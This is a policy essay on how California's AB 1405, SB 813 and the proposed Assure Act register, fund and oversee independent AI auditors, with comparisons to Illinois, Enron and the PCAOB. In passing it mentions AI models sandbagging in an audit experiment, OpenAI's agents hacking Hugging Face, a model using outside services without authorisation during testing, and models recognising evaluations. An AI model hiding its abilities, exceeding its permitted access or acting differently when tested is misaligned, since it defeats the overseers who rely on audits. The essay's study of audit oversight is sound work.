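AB 1405 has better rules than the Illinois Act for disclosing an audit's limits. It requires the auditor to list anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. But the auditor is only required to give the report to the audited company, and no one has to publish it or send it to the agency. As a result, a company that withheld evidence may be the only one told about the gaps.

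Enforcement depends on complaints. The agency may investigate after it receives a report of misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. A company has no reason to complain about a lenient audit, and the public may never see the audit report. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations of its rules. It does not similarly protect an auditor who finds a dangerous model and wants to warn a regulator.

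Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's, including the AICPA's attestation standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. An accounting firm and an AI safety non-profit could therefore make the same mistake in the same kind of audit and answer to different authorities. This arrangement avoids duplicating rules that accountants already follow, but the board would need people who can judge whether an accountant tested a model properly.

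Running the register may be expensive. For a 2025 version of the bill, the agency estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year. One of the Big Four accounting firms could easily afford this, but a small non-profit might leave the market.

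### The standards commission that legislators dropped

For most of its time in the legislature, SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The commission was in the January version of the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By July, the bill gave it seven members, including two from AI businesses, an academic expert and representatives of workers and civil society, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

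The commission would have written minimum compliance standards, with criteria for meeting state law, and advanced safety standards, to identify systems that went substantially further. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) welcomed the change but still considered a state framework for IVOs premature.

Legislators weakened or delayed other provisions of the two bills too:

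| Subject | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for AI audits | A state commission writes them | The agency considers existing standards, and IVOs propose their own methods |
| What an IVO should be able to do | Verify that a system has reached an appropriate level of risk and will maintain it | Assess risks and identify the metrics and methods for doing so |
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned while taking part in the audit |
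| Confidential information | The auditor may not disclose it, with some exceptions | No specific rule |
| Start of the auditor register | January 2027 | January 2029 |

Suppose an IVO finds that a model gives dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. The July draft would have required the IVO to be able to judge whether that rate was acceptable. Under the enacted law, expertise in measuring the rate may be enough, in which case the IVO's work would be an evaluation rather than an audit.

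The shorter employment ban would also allow an auditor to accept a job with the developer days after signing a favourable report, provided the two had not discussed it before the audit ended. Even without such a discussion, an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid offending the company.

The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably objected that the commission's seven members could not have enough expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI, whereas established standards organisations draw on thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would be advisory or would in effect bind companies. The Assembly committee suggested that working groups could develop individual standards and recommend them to the commission.

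The enacted law kept working groups and dropped the commission. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature. But the law does not require anyone to turn the findings into a standard. The Senate approved an earlier version with the commission 31 to 7 and accepted the final version 37 to 0.

TechNet, a trade association that opposed the commission, had also signed a letter with the Chamber and others complaining that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. These positions are compatible if national or international bodies write the standards instead. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, and conflicting state rules would waste effort. But national and international bodies have not yet produced detailed criteria for frontier AI, and California no longer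 has anyone assigned to write them.

California has repeatedly dropped audit requirements as well. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, required an annual outside audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The results would have gone to the Attorney General. Illinois later adopted much the same idea.

### The Assure Act

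California lawmakers are trying again with a bill described in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from December 7. The bill would put outside auditors inside companies that build AI and let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

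If the Assure Act passes, it could give embedded auditors a more secure position than that of the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI, who are there by agreement with the companies. The auditors' independence would depend on who appoints them, who pays them and whether a developer can restrict what they examine. The IVOs that California plans to designate under SB 813 are obvious candidates for the work.

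The power to halt training would also make an auditor's mistakes more serious. In the sandbagging experiment, a skilled team with deep access wrongly flagged all three models that weren't hiding their abilities. A similar false alarm could stop an expensive training run, and a missed warning could let a dangerous one continue. Officials would need to know how strong the auditor's evidence was, as well as its conclusion.

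### How many organisations could do the work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of algorithmic auditing as an occupation. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved such audits or directly related to them, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly through accreditation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers how AI assurance might become a profession.

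The 2022 count is a poor guide to frontier auditing because it came before ChatGPT and covered a field that had mostly studied narrower systems. The organisations publicly named as working inside Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 are METR, Accenture, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, and Accenture has only recently started. Governments also have testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Few organisations have relevant experience, though the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups exaggerated when they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

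A rough calculation suggests that the audits would not require an impossibly large number of people. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the work of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The Illinois Act lists ten matters that a safety framework must address. If auditing each took as much work, one developer would need about 275 person-weeks, or six people for a year, and six developers would need 36 people. The true figure could be several times higher, since some of these matters, such as the security of model weights, are broader than METR's question. Even then, finding enough people would be easier than finding people with the right skills and no ties to the companies.

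Auditors also need computing power. METR used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator that relies on the audited company's model could miss evidence if the model has been trained, deliberately or not, to overlook faults in related models. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would be a sensible check.

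The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards apply, and how auditors are held accountable. California is starting with those rules, while Illinois expects the demand created by its audit requirement to produce auditors. The Illinois requirement begins on January 1, 2028, the same day as California's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria, so the first developers to comply in Illinois will probably have to choose an auditor before California has designated any.

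### Why the client's money matters

California and Illinois both let the audited company pay its auditor, and both forbid fees that depend on the result. The case of the energy company Enron shows why that ban is not enough. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Even without a bonus for a clean opinion, Andersen had a reason to keep Enron satisfied, because it could then expect the same income the next year. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A few weeks later, after Enron complained, Andersen removed a partner who had objected to Enron's accounting from his role in reviewing it. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

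Enron provided less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, although it mattered far more to the local office and the partners who served it. A specialist AI auditor might have only four or five sizable potential clients. If one of them supplied a quarter of its income, losing that client would force the auditor to lay off staff. The auditor might soften a conclusion even if the client never threatened to leave.

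Restrictions on consulting remove one source of pressure on auditors to please developers, and California's independence rule may cover some consulting contracts, but the audit fee remains another source. A regulator could remove more of the pressure by choosing the auditor and setting the price, even if the developer still paid, because the auditor would no longer have to please the developer to be rehired.

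A common fund would further separate auditors from the developers they audit. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that government provide or arrange pooled funding for evaluators and explore a licensing system for them. If a state charged each large developer 0.1 percent of its revenue, a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold would pay $500,000, and one with revenue of $30 billion would pay $30 million. The larger payment alone would exceed the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit at their third level, though their estimate may be low.

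The best evidence for a common fund is the trial of environmental auditors mentioned earlier, which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Besides paying auditors from a common fund, the trial assigned them to factories at random, gave them a fixed fee and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. These results support the combination of changes, but they can't show that a common fund would have worked alone. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might do as little work as possible.

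METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access and computing. Charitable funding may also not cover annual audits of every large developer, especially if donors lose interest.

### Who could oversee AI auditors

The PCAOB, the US auditing regulator created after Enron, has the most complete set of powers. It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects finished audits and punishes violations. Its inspectors read the files of selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work, so it doesn't need to compete for clients.

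Inspectors in an AI version could read METR's confidential notes and judge whether 15 interviews were enough for its conclusion about Anthropic. Because there are so few frontier developers, they could review every audit instead of a sample. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026, would have given a federal centre some of the necessary powers by letting it license IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their audit results, and suspend or revoke their licences.

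An AI inspectorate would face two difficulties. Its inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers' safety teams, so many would be judging former colleagues. The inspectorate would also have no equivalent of accounting principles, so it could judge how carefully an auditor had tested a safeguard but not how well the safeguard should work.

David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that publishing fixed standards for AI audits can do harm, because the technology soon outgrows them and organisations accumulate inconsistent rules that nobody follows. They propose a permanent board that would keep updating audit methods and standards. For example, once models began to recognise tests, the board could require auditors to measure this evaluation awareness without waiting years for a new edition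 of the standards. California's abandoned commission would have done part of this job, since it would have been required to review its standards regularly.

Constant revision makes results harder to compare from year to year and gives companies more chances to lobby for easier rules. The board's members would need protection from industry pressure, much as auditors do. A board that only writes standards can't tell whether auditors follow them, so it would work alongside an inspectorate rather than replace one.

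Accreditation is easier to set up. An accreditation body checks an audit firm's procedures and the competence of its staff against a published standard, and may watch the firm's auditors at work. SB 813's designation of IVOs is a similar system run by the state. Accreditation can exclude unqualified firms, but a firm with excellent procedures can still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

Accreditors often check testing laboratories by sending them samples whose contents the accreditors already know. California could test AI auditors the same way by giving each applicant several models, some with planted flaws and some without, and counting the flaws it misses and the ones it reports wrongly. SB 813 already lets the agency demand documents that verify an application, and AB 1405 makes auditors explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The test results would be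 better evidence than a list of qualifications. Auditors would also need retesting, because an auditor who can find last year's planted flaws may miss those in a newer model.

Some tests may be too sensitive to leave to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024) draws on a study of nine audit systems in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which resemble established work in other industries. For example, a government laboratory might test whether a model can help design a pathogen, and an accounting firm might check that the developer's safety committee met before each release.

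This division makes sense because government scientists may already have clearance to read secret material about weapons, and they don't depend on the developer for future contracts. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, and governments would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. A government that wants its own country's developers to win an AI race may also prefer not to hear about problems with their systems.

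Public testers make mistakes too, as the UK AI Security Institute did when a model it was testing used outside services without authorisation. Their work needs checking, preferably by someone outside the department that runs them. There is a modest precedent in New York, where the State Comptroller's auditors found possible violations of the hiring law that the city's inspectors had missed.
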